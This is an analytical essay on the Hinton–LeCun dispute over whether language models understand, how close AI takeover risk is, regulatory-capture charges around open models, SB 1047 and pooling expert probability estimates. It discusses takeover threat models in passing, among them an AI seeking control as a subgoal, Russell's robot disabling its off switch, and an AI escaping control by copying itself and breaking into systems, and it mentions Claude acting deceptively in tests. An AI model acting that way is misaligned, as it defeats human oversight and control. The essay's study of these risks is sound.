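*Understanding Understanding* (2024) lists several reasons people give for denying that language models understand, including that they lack a world model, an intention to communicate, senses or consciousness. A system could have some of these and lack others, and Hinton and LeCun were arguing about at least three different things.

One question was whether language models internally represent what words refer to. Researchers had tested this on a small scale by training a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. So the network was using a model of the board that it had learned from the lists of moves.

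Weeks before the exchange, Tegmark had co-written a paper reporting something similar for real places. He and a colleague fed place names to a language model and trained a simple formula to estimate latitude and longitude from its internal activity. The formula worked on places they had left out of its training. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the conclusion that the model had a map of the world. The model's internal activity certainly contained location data, but unlike the Othello experiment, this method does not show whether the model uses it.

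*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from research on the models' inner workings that they can develop a form of organisation that deserves to be called "understanding". Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, was more sceptical in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). He treated understanding as having a consistent world model and said that the world models of current language models fall short. He and his colleagues had trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. But the map implied by its answers contained streets that do not exist, and its accuracy fell to about two thirds when the researchers closed 1 percent of the real streets. An inner model can evidently be good enough for ordinary use but fail when conditions change.

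Researchers also argued about whether language models can reason and plan, which is a separate ability from understanding. In December 2023 LeCun wrote that the models go directly from prompt to answer, "skipping the step of reasoning". Within a year OpenAI had released models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This made his description of language models out of date, although he wanted a different kind of system, one that reasons with abstract representations before putting the result into words.

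Hinton also thought that the models have experiences. According to Marcus's *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, CBS's Scott Pelley asked Hinton in October 2023 whether they have experiences of their own, and Hinton answered, "In the same sense as people do, yes." His usual example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. If someone puts a prism in front of the camera, the arm points to one side of the object in front of it. When told about the prism, the chatbot says it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton argues that it is using the words "subjective experience" exactly as people do.

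The example shows that a machine could use the words correctly, but it might do so without having any experiences. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine such a machine, a chatbot called Z that outperforms people on every test but seems to experience nothing. They define *functional understanding* of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert. *Conscious understanding* also requires subjective experience. Z understands everything in the functional sense and nothing in the conscious sense, and they think many disputes about language models are really about which definition to use.

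Neither Hinton's nor LeCun's view of the danger depended on whether language models have subjective experience. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Hinton explained that "get more control" is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. A system could pursue it without feeling anything, but it would have to work out which actions bring control. Hinton's view therefore depended on the models being close to having good world models and the ability to plan, and LeCun's on their being a long way off.

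### From understanding to danger

Hinton reasoned roughly that if language models already understand what people write, researchers have found the main ingredient of intelligence, and further improvement will take the models past human ability. He thought that control would be useful to a system more capable than people and that nobody knew how to stop it from wanting control, so he concluded that the danger was near.

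LeCun reasoned in the opposite direction:

1. Language models have no adequate world model and cannot plan.
2. Making them larger will not give them these abilities.
3. A system without these abilities cannot reach human-level intelligence, let alone take over.
4. A design that has them is many years away.

He therefore thought the danger was distant. In an interview quoted in Leiter Reports' *AI is "dumber than a cat"* (2024), he compared the models unfavourably with pets, then called the fear that AI would soon become dangerously powerful "complete B.S."

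Much depends on how far away the new design is. In December 2023 LeCun mocked forecasts by joking that for most serious people the correct statement was "Human-level AI is always 10-20 years away". Taken literally, this is close to what Hinton told CBS that March, that general-purpose AI was 20 years away or less. People can disagree completely about language models and still expect human-level AI at about the same time.

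LeCun would also value the extra years less than someone who expected to use them for safety research, because he thought nobody could make human-level AI safe until there was a plausible design for it.

A bigger difficulty is that LeCun was trying to build the missing abilities himself. His company, AMI Labs, had raised more than $1 billion by the spring of 2026, according to Brown University (2026). Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it foresees being switched off. A language model that cannot foresee this has no reason to do the same, but a successful system of LeCun's design could foresee it. His argument from missing abilities would then no longer apply, and safety would depend entirely on the guardrails.

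Other people's views show that the two questions are only loosely connected. Ng agreed with Hinton in a recorded conversation that language models understand the world, but he could not see how AI would kill everyone. Marcus took the opposite view on both questions. He wrote in November 2023 that LeCun was right about understanding and that Hinton had no real argument, "just an intuition". But on risk and regulation, he thought LeCun had no plausible argument, only "a hope that everything turn out alright".

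Marcus had a stake in the first verdict, since he had denied for years that neural networks understand, and he was amused to see LeCun "taking a Marcusian position". "Just an intuition" was also unfair to Hinton, who had an argument from prediction, though it has a gap. Marcus was more accurate about risk. LeCun had a case that the danger was not close, but for what happens after human-level AI arrives, he relied mainly on his confidence in guardrails and the people who would design them.

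### Could a system be dangerous without understanding anything?

A machine can do harm without understanding. LeCun himself told the *Financial Times* in May 2024, according to Slashdot, that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. A hospital that relied on a language model for prescriptions could kill patients because the model did not understand medicine.

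But people would notice these deaths and could stop using the model. To cause extinction, the harm would have to continue while billions of people tried to stop it. A system with little understanding might still contribute to extinction if people connected it to weapons they could not recall, or if it helped someone make a pathogen that spread by itself. Neither case requires the AI to outwit anyone, because human decisions or biology would cause most of the harm.

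A takeover, by contrast, would require functional understanding of at least some tasks, such as breaking into computers and deceiving people, because a system that seized control against resistance would have to predict what people would do and plan around it. It would not need to be conscious. A chess program beats every human player, whether or not it really understands chess. Bengio's definition of a rogue AI, as quoted by jai, accordingly mentions only autonomy and harmful behaviour.

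LeCun's point about planning is relevant to whether AI could take over, but Hinton's point about experience is not. Planning is also easier to test, because researchers can measure how well a system finds security flaws or carries out a long project without first agreeing on what "understand" means.

### The debate since 2025

At Toronto Tech Week in June 2025, Hinton argued that language models understand language, that they can have subjective experience and that AI could pose an existential risk (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). His former student Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". Frosst agreed that safety was important but disputed the extent and nature of the risks. Hinton's case for risk did not need the claim about consciousness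 and would have been easier to defend without it.

In December 2025 LeCun debated Adam Brown, who leads a research group working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, in *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), an episode of the series *Scientific Controversies*. The host, Janna Levin, asked them whether language models understand. Brown said yes and LeCun said "sort of". LeCun had never quite said no, and he now argued that the models' understanding was superficial because it had no basis in physical reality.

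LeCun supported this with a calculation, which TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* reports. A leading language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text, which would take a person half a million years to read. A child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about the same amount of data through sight alone. LeCun concluded that text is a poor substitute for the world. But the comparison does not show that understanding requires visual data. People who have been blind from birth understand the physical world without it, though they do have touch and hearing.

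Brown replied that a machine can overtake people even if it needs more examples than they do. Chess programs play far more games than any grandmaster and still end up much stronger. He also cited research that had found problem-solving circuits inside language models, and a Google system that had beaten all but the top dozen contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad on new problems. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, both men expected a renaissance rather than doomsday, but Brown was more worried than LeCun and mentioned tests in which Anthropic's model Claude had behaved deceptively. LeCun's own test was clearing a dinner table and loading a dishwasher, which he said a language model would never be able to do.

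By October 2026 LeCun had made an exception for mathematics and software development. At a press event in Seoul, he said that in other fields current AI only reproduces knowledge humans have accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity.

Brown's Olympiad example had already supported this conclusion, because the problems were new and the system could not have memorised their solutions. LeCun's May 2024 claim that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" is no longer tenable for mathematics.

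LeCun can explain the exception without giving up his theory. He told Brown that current methods work for discrete symbols and fail for the continuous physical world. Mathematics and software consist of symbols, and a computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can reward a model for correct answers millions of times. It is harder to check that many attempts at a physical task such as loading a dishwasher.

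But the exception for software matters if the question is whether AI could escape control. An AI trying to copy itself, break into other systems or help build a better AI would need to be good at software, and it could pay people to do physical work. So it could take control long before it could do without people. Its weakness in the physical world is more reassuring about extinction, because a system that killed everyone while it still needed people to run power stations and repair its hardware would soon stop working.

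## Do the warnings serve companies that want to restrict open models?

In late October 2023, LeCun and Ng began to argue that some companies were using the fear that AI might kill everyone to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain. They thought such rules would hurt the developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

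### The exchange of October 2023

Tegmark started the argument on 29 October, three days before the British government's summit, by telling LeCun on X that he would love to hear him "make arguments rather than acronyms". He wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case for existential risk, and he listed people who had made that case. According to DailyAI, the list included Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

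LeCun answered the same day that those three executives were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment". He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he said he had already made "lots of arguments" that the doomsday scenarios were preposterous. He said the prospect of a few companies controlling AI "keeps me up at night". VentureBeat noted that Bengio had written in *The Globe and Mail* a few days earlier that the risks of AI were keeping him up at night too.

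On 30 October, *The Australian Financial Review* published an interview with Ng. Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023) reproduces the headline. VentureBeat and a summary in Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) attributed the word "lying" to Ng himself, but it does not appear in the remarks that Business Insider and SiliconANGLE quoted at length. In those remarks, Ng said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called this fear a weapon for lobbyists but didn't name any company.

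Ng said that two bad ideas, that AI could end civilisation and that it should be subject to burdensome licensing, had combined to produce the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring a licence for AI. He wanted technology companies to be more transparent and preferred thoughtful regulation to none, but he feared that the rules many governments were considering would be worse than having no rules.

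Even without the word "lying", Ng was accusing some companies of bad faith, but he also argued on other grounds. Five days before the interview, in The Batch (2023), he discussed the answers he got when he asked worried people how extinction might happen. Some feared that a bad actor would use AI to make a bioweapon, and others feared that an AI would wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have done to other species.

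Hinton replied on X on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy". He said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and called this a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". Hinton overstated Ng's claim, because a company can exploit an idea that other people sincerely believe. But his example was a good answer to anyone who thought that only people with something to sell were worried.

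LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He also joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning his employer, Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying about AI existential risk".

He then added, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," although he had just used it, and praising one company for not lying implies that others do. But he also said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they exaggerated the danger, wrongly believed superhuman AI was very close, and had a superiority complex that made them think they could be trusted with AI but the public could not.

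Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made a version of the charge that could be true even if no one was lying. She called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and said large companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position.

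### From policy to truth

The accusation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Warnings about extinction make strict rules for AI more likely.
2. Strict rules favour large companies with closed models.
3. The people giving the warnings gain from such rules.
4. So the warnings deserve less belief.

The policy claims that warnings lead to strict rules and that strict rules help large companies are both plausible. According to Brookings, Altman had asked Congress for an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licences. The president of Microsoft soon said something similar. Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at one with $10 million. Another problem for open models is that their developers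 cannot recall them.

But the effect depends on which developers a rule covers. Musk responded to Ng's interview by writing that "giant supercomputer clusters" were the risk, "not some startup in a garage". A rule that applied only above a very high level of computing power would exempt the startup, but it could still apply to Meta, which had huge clusters and released open models.

Whether the people giving the warnings would gain from strict rules depends on the person. The claim is somewhat plausible for the three executives LeCun named. In a memo leaked in 2023, someone at Google worried about competition from open models, which were doing things with $100 that the company struggled to do with $10 million. The claim is less plausible for Hinton, who had left Google, for Bengio, who was a university professor, and for Tegmark, who wanted the largest developers to stop training bigger models.

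Even if executives have a commercial motive to warn of extinction, it doesn't follow that the danger isn't real. Suppose an executive would give the warning with a probability of 90 percent whether or not the danger was real, because it is good for business either way. The warning is then no evidence either way, so a listener who thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that the danger was real should still think so.

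Now suppose that a professor with nothing to gain would have a 60 percent chance of giving the warning if the danger was real and a 20 percent chance if it was not. The professor's warning should raise her estimate from 10 to 25 percent. So a motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, and anyone who had taken the executive's warning at face value should become less worried. But the motive doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the executive spoke. It also has no bearing on arguments that people can check for themselves, such as Russell's example of the coffee robot.

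LeCun usually accepted that the academics were sincere. In late November 2023, replying to Tegmark, he called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry. The term means people who serve someone else's interests without realising it, so LeCun was claiming that the warnings helped these companies without accusing Tegmark of dishonesty.

He described the supposed connection at greater length in a list called "The Doomer's Delusion", which Muffett copied in full in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*. The list starts with the belief that AI is likely to kill everyone, and "hence" that a few companies must monopolise it under tight control, AI systems must have a remote kill switch, developers must be liable forever for misuse of their models, and governments must ban open source. The remaining items describe a campaign to frighten the public, funded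 by "well-intentioned but clueless billionaires" and using a false claim that most prominent scientists agree.

There is a large gap in the reasoning at the word "hence". Someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has little reason to want a monopoly, because the monopolist's AI could kill everyone too. The pause letter was aimed at the same companies that LeCun expected to benefit, and Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superintelligence. The list also contains no argument against the belief it starts from, and if that belief were true, a remote kill switch would be a modest precaution.

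### What technology executives said

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, reviewed technology executives' public statements and found that most leaders of the largest companies dismissed the risk of extinction or avoided the subject. If those companies were spreading fear to obtain strict rules, their leaders should have been among the loudest people warning of extinction.

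Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of such a firm who had explicitly said AI posed an existential risk. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos had called it overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said AI was no different from how microwaves work.

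The exceptions included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the extinction statement, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of AI.

The executives who had warned of extinction mostly ran specialised AI companies, and some of them began to sound more cheerful as their companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei, whom Lovely considered the most genuinely worried of them, published a long essay that October about how well things could go. An employee at one of the companies told Lovely that in private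 the founders' fears were usually "quite a genuine concern".

A reader objected that Altman's record also fits a man who used the fear of extinction to attract money, then dropped the subject when caution became unprofitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible and thought OpenAI had gained more from the hype than anyone else. But he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

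The review weakens Ng's accusation more than LeCun's. Ng had blamed "large tech companies", but most of their leaders were playing down the danger. LeCun had named three executives who had warned of it. Ng later broadened his accusation to individuals, writing in a Halloween letter in The Batch that some AI scientists and developers had "direct incentives" to create fear of AI.

### The interests of Meta and Mistral

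LeCun's own views suited his employer, Meta. The company might have turned its open Llama models into a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google had done with Android for phones, and earned money from services built on top (The Decoder made this comparison in 2023). Strict rules for open models would have threatened that plan.

Meta also had an interest in calming fears about AI before it released Llama. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

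This should make LeCun's reassurances less believable, by the same reasoning he used to accuse Altman. The Decoder defended him, arguing that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so he was probably saying what he believed, and that he might even have been responsible for Meta's strategy.

A better test of sincerity is whether someone's view changes when their interests do. LeCun did well on this test, because in 2026, after leaving Meta, he defended open models at the United Nations much as he had in 2023. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes the speech, in which LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role in training a shared global model, but "that didn't quite fly". He still had his own projects to promote, but his view was evidently not just Meta's.

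Cédric O, the former minister, had joined Mistral, which published open models. During the November 2023 argument, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the French, German and Italian governments opposed rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies like Mistral make. LeCun reposted O's reply to what he called Tegmark's "ignominious accusations of corruption" surrounding the law. Marcus thought O had arguably done "a 180" on regulation. If so, the change came with a new job, which makes a commercial motive more plausible, but O could still have been right that the proposed rules were bad.

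Ignoring everyone with a commercial interest would rule out Altman and Amodei, but also LeCun, O, and Ng, who ran an AI investment fund. Hinton and Bengio would remain, so judging people by motive weakens LeCun's side of the argument more than theirs.

### Should powerful models be open?

Governments still have to decide whether companies may publish the weights of very capable models, regardless of who profits. Tegmark had urged them to act against open models that autumn, saying "dangerous technology should not be open source". A British expert had compared Meta's release of Llama 2 to giving people a template for a nuclear bomb.

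Hinton used this comparison on 31 October 2023. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding sarcastically that it should be fine because the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys.

The comparison fails in several ways. A nuclear weapon has almost no peaceful use, while people use the same AI model to write software, translate documents and learn chemistry. Llama 2 was also roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and nobody had shown that it could kill large numbers of people. Finally, someone with instructions for a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments control. A dangerous open model could therefore be worse than a published bomb design, because the weights are the finished product and anyone with suitable computers can copy and run them.

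But Hinton was mocking a particular argument for openness, that good people with powerful AI could always defeat bad people who had it. Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another mainly by threatening retaliation, because they cannot reliably stop an attack. That threat would not deter a terrorist who wanted to die or an AI that nobody could identify.

LeCun's stronger argument for openness was that people would soon get most of their information through AI assistants. If governments regulated open models out of existence, he wrote in his reply to Tegmark, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet". Tangermann quotes him in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* as saying that openness was the only way to make AI reflect "the entirety of human knowledge and culture". In his 2026 speech he added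 that no AI system is unbiased, so people need many different assistants, just as they need many newspapers. He proposed that countries train a common model by exchanging its parameters while keeping their data at home, and then adapt it to their own languages and values.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that restrictions would not stop the most dangerous actors, who could train their own models or obtain existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail. Only very rich or unscrupulous groups would then have the most powerful technology, and they could become more powerful than any state.

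This is a good reason to fear concentrated control, and would remain one even if the risk of extinction were large. But a government that restricts a model can allow its release a year later, while nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Concentrated power can also be hard to reverse, so this difference doesn't settle the matter, but it does favour testing a very capable model before its developer publishes the weights.

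LeCun also thought good AIs could protect people from bad ones. In December 2023, he approvingly reposted a comment on X that described this idea as one of humanity's best bets. The comment linked the idea to an alliance of good AIs that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called a "Leviathan".

The idea works best where defenders can stop attacks quickly and recover from the ones they miss, as they often can in computer security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could not use the leading American closed models to defend itself, so it defended itself with open Chinese models, according to Platformer. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

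Defence is harder in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending a population would take years even in the best case. Open release could also increase the number of people able to try, which would make it harder to stop every attempt. If defenders have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt to start a pandemic, independently of the others, they have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of ten attempts but only a 13 percent chance of stopping all of 200.

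If the bad AI is a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, the good AIs must also be roughly as capable and reliably on humanity's side. So the proposal depends on solving the control problem LeCun and Yudkowsky argued about, at least for the good AIs.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 gave the large companies a chance to support the kind of rules LeCun had accused them of wanting. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and LeCun and Ng opposed it.

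Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it too. Meta released open models, so its opposition fits LeCun's theory, but the opposition of Google and OpenAI does not. In 2023 LeCun had accused their executives of seeking regulation to suppress open competitors, yet both companies argued against the first serious American attempt to impose binding safety rules on the most powerful models.

The companies that opposed California's SB 1047 might have preferred a federal law they could help write, so their opposition doesn't prove that they never wanted regulatory capture. Anthropic fits the regulatory capture theory better. It asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Elon Musk also supported the bill, even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

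The worry about open models was reasonable. Early versions of the bill left developers unsure whether they would have to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which they could not do. Senator Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control. Small startups were unlikely to reach the threshold, but they might have depended on open models from companies that did, and a large developer worried about lawsuits might have stopped releasing them. So the bill could have harmed open development even though two of the companies LeCun suspected had opposed it.

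### LeCun's charge against Anthropic

In November 2025 LeCun turned his attention to Anthropic. The company had reported on 13 November that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed its AI to attack 30 organisations that September, including government agencies in several countries. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Hassan and Ernst (2025), two American senators, quoted Anthropic's description of the campaign as the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

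Senator Chris Murphy responded to Anthropic's report on AI-driven espionage by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun told him on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He said Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Stack quoted a critic who complained that the whole report was about how Anthropic's AI could help intruders and neglected what defenders needed.

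The report was an odd argument for restricting open models, because the hackers had used a closed one, and it was embarrassing for Anthropic that they had got so far. However, Anthropic could detect the campaign and intervene because it ran the model on its own servers. The developer of an open model could not have done this for downloaded copies. Security specialists would need to judge whether the report understated how much the hackers did themselves, which can't be inferred from Anthropic's motives.

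In 2026 LeCun dismissed the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was good at finding security flaws. "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion," he wrote, according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to the security company Aisle, which had said smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis.

Anthropic's warnings also hurt the company itself. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of helping to bring this about, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The *Financial Times* had found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. LeCun opposed the ban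 even though it hurt a company he had been attacking for months, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

The next month, the release of a powerful Chinese open model, Kimi K3, led American officials to consider action against open models. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging them not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had accused in 2023, only Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI and Google still depended on selling access to closed models, just as Anthropic did, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so their business model had not made them campaign for a ban.

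Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

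Some of these measures would help Anthropic commercially. Export controls would slow Chinese competitors, and a model that failed a safety test could be harder to fix if it was open. But a safety test is much narrower than a ban, and LeCun accepted the regulation of products. Publishing a model's weights is arguably deploying a product, although LeCun would probably call it sharing research.

The investor David Sacks made nearly the same accusation as LeCun. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he said Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open models. Amodei had just written in a long post on X that the choice between regulation that concentrates power and the wide distribution of AI was a false one (Fortune, 2026).

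In October LeCun gave a different explanation of Amodei's behaviour, saying in an interview quoted by Constantin, "I think he's completely deluded." On 22 November he again questioned Amodei's motives, writing on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that open models would become illegal "and he would stay in control" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Anthropic had gone public the week before, so it had a clear commercial interest. But LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023, in which Amodei had warned that nobody can monitor or recall a model after its release.

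If Amodei is deluded, he believes his warnings, so LeCun needs other evidence that their purpose is to outlaw open models. A person can still be both deluded and self-interested, since people easily believe what benefits them.

GPT-2 is only partial evidence that the warnings serve companies that want to restrict open models. OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior researcher, withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. That fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) cites a Cornell test in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. But OpenAI's warning was about misinformation, not extinction, and the company published the full model that November, which a company trying to make open models illegal would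 be unlikely to do.

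## How much should the opinions of other experts count?

In November 2023 Hinton complained on X that LeCun thought the risk of AI taking over was tiny. He argued that this meant LeCun was giving a lot of weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of "many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that those experts had started from false assumptions.

Hinton's post was about how far people should shift their views towards those of equally knowledgeable people, a question philosophers had been debating for years. It contained no new reason to think AI is dangerous.

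### Equal weight or one's own reasons

Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has a special reason to think the other made the mistake, so Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defended a similar position that year, which he called the "equal weight view", and Hinton's complaint relies on something like it.

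Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 for standing by one's own reasons. If the friend who got $43 did the sum correctly, the numbers on the bill support $43, even after the other friend makes a mistake. Kelly later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but he thought the original evidence still counted. LeCun's reply, that it doesn't matter how many experts share the assumptions if they are false, is close to Kelly's earlier view.

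But Hinton could have sent LeCun the same reply. Someone who has made a subtle mistake can feel as sure as someone who has reasoned well. Christensen therefore thinks people should judge a peer's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. LeCun did rely on it, because he discounted the other experts for the assumptions he and they disagreed about.

Christensen allows an exception for absurd answers. If a friend says each person's share of a bill is $450 when the whole bill is less than that, the others don't have to move their answers toward the friend's. LeCun called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterous", so he probably thought the other experts had made a mistake of this kind. But a friend would normally withdraw the $450 once someone pointed out the total. Bengio had heard LeCun's reasons at least since their 2019 Facebook argument and still disagreed, so the mistake,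 whoever made it, is harder to see than an arithmetic error.

LeCun has a better defence in Elga's paper. Elga noticed that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer on that subject. LeCun and Hinton also disagreed about whether language models understand what they say. LeCun could therefore regard Hinton as a peer on neural networks but not on the risk of takeover. But Hinton could say the same of LeCun, so this defence would not help an outsider decide which of them to believe.

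### How to average two experts

People who agree to give each other's opinions equal weight still have to decide how to combine their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent and an equally qualified expert puts it at 10 percent. The plain average is about 5 percent.

They could instead take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.01 percent means odds of 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives

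√(1/9,999 × 1/9) ≈ 1/300,

which is a probability of about 0.3 percent. Both rules treat the experts equally, but one answer is 15 times the other. To get 0.3 percent from a plain weighted average, the optimist would have to give the pessimist only about 3 percent of the weight. So the choice of rule can matter as much as how humble the optimist is.

The plain average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which, since a half chance of 10 percent and a half chance of 0.01 percent come to about 5 percent. An advantage of the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether the experts combine their views before or after they learn something new. If a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the combined odds go from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30 either way. With the plain average, combining first gives about 35 percent, while updating first gives about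 26 percent.

But the geometric rule gives a lot of influence to anyone who states an extreme number, and a single answer of zero makes the combined figure zero. If the optimist says 0.0001 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the combined figure falls from 0.3 to 0.03 percent, while the plain average hardly changes.

Hinton inferred from LeCun's low estimate that LeCun was not deferring to other experts. The inference is sound with the plain average, because an expert who gives equal weight to a peer at 10 percent cannot end up below 5 percent. With the geometric rule, the expert could end up at 0.01 percent, but only by starting at about one in 11 million. A minuscule estimate is therefore hard to defend under either rule as the result of listening to worried peers. LeCun instead defended his estimate by saying that those peers were wrong.

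Hinton did take some of his own advice. In public he usually put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 percent, and he explained in 2024 that he had lowered the figure to allow for the opinions of others. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that his independent estimate is above 50 percent.

### The Facebook exchange of October 2023

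A month before he dismissed the other experts' assumptions, LeCun appealed to the number of experts on his own side. In a Facebook post, which The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* dates to October 2023, he called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant those who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who believed that people could make AI safe and that open source was the best way to do it. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat.

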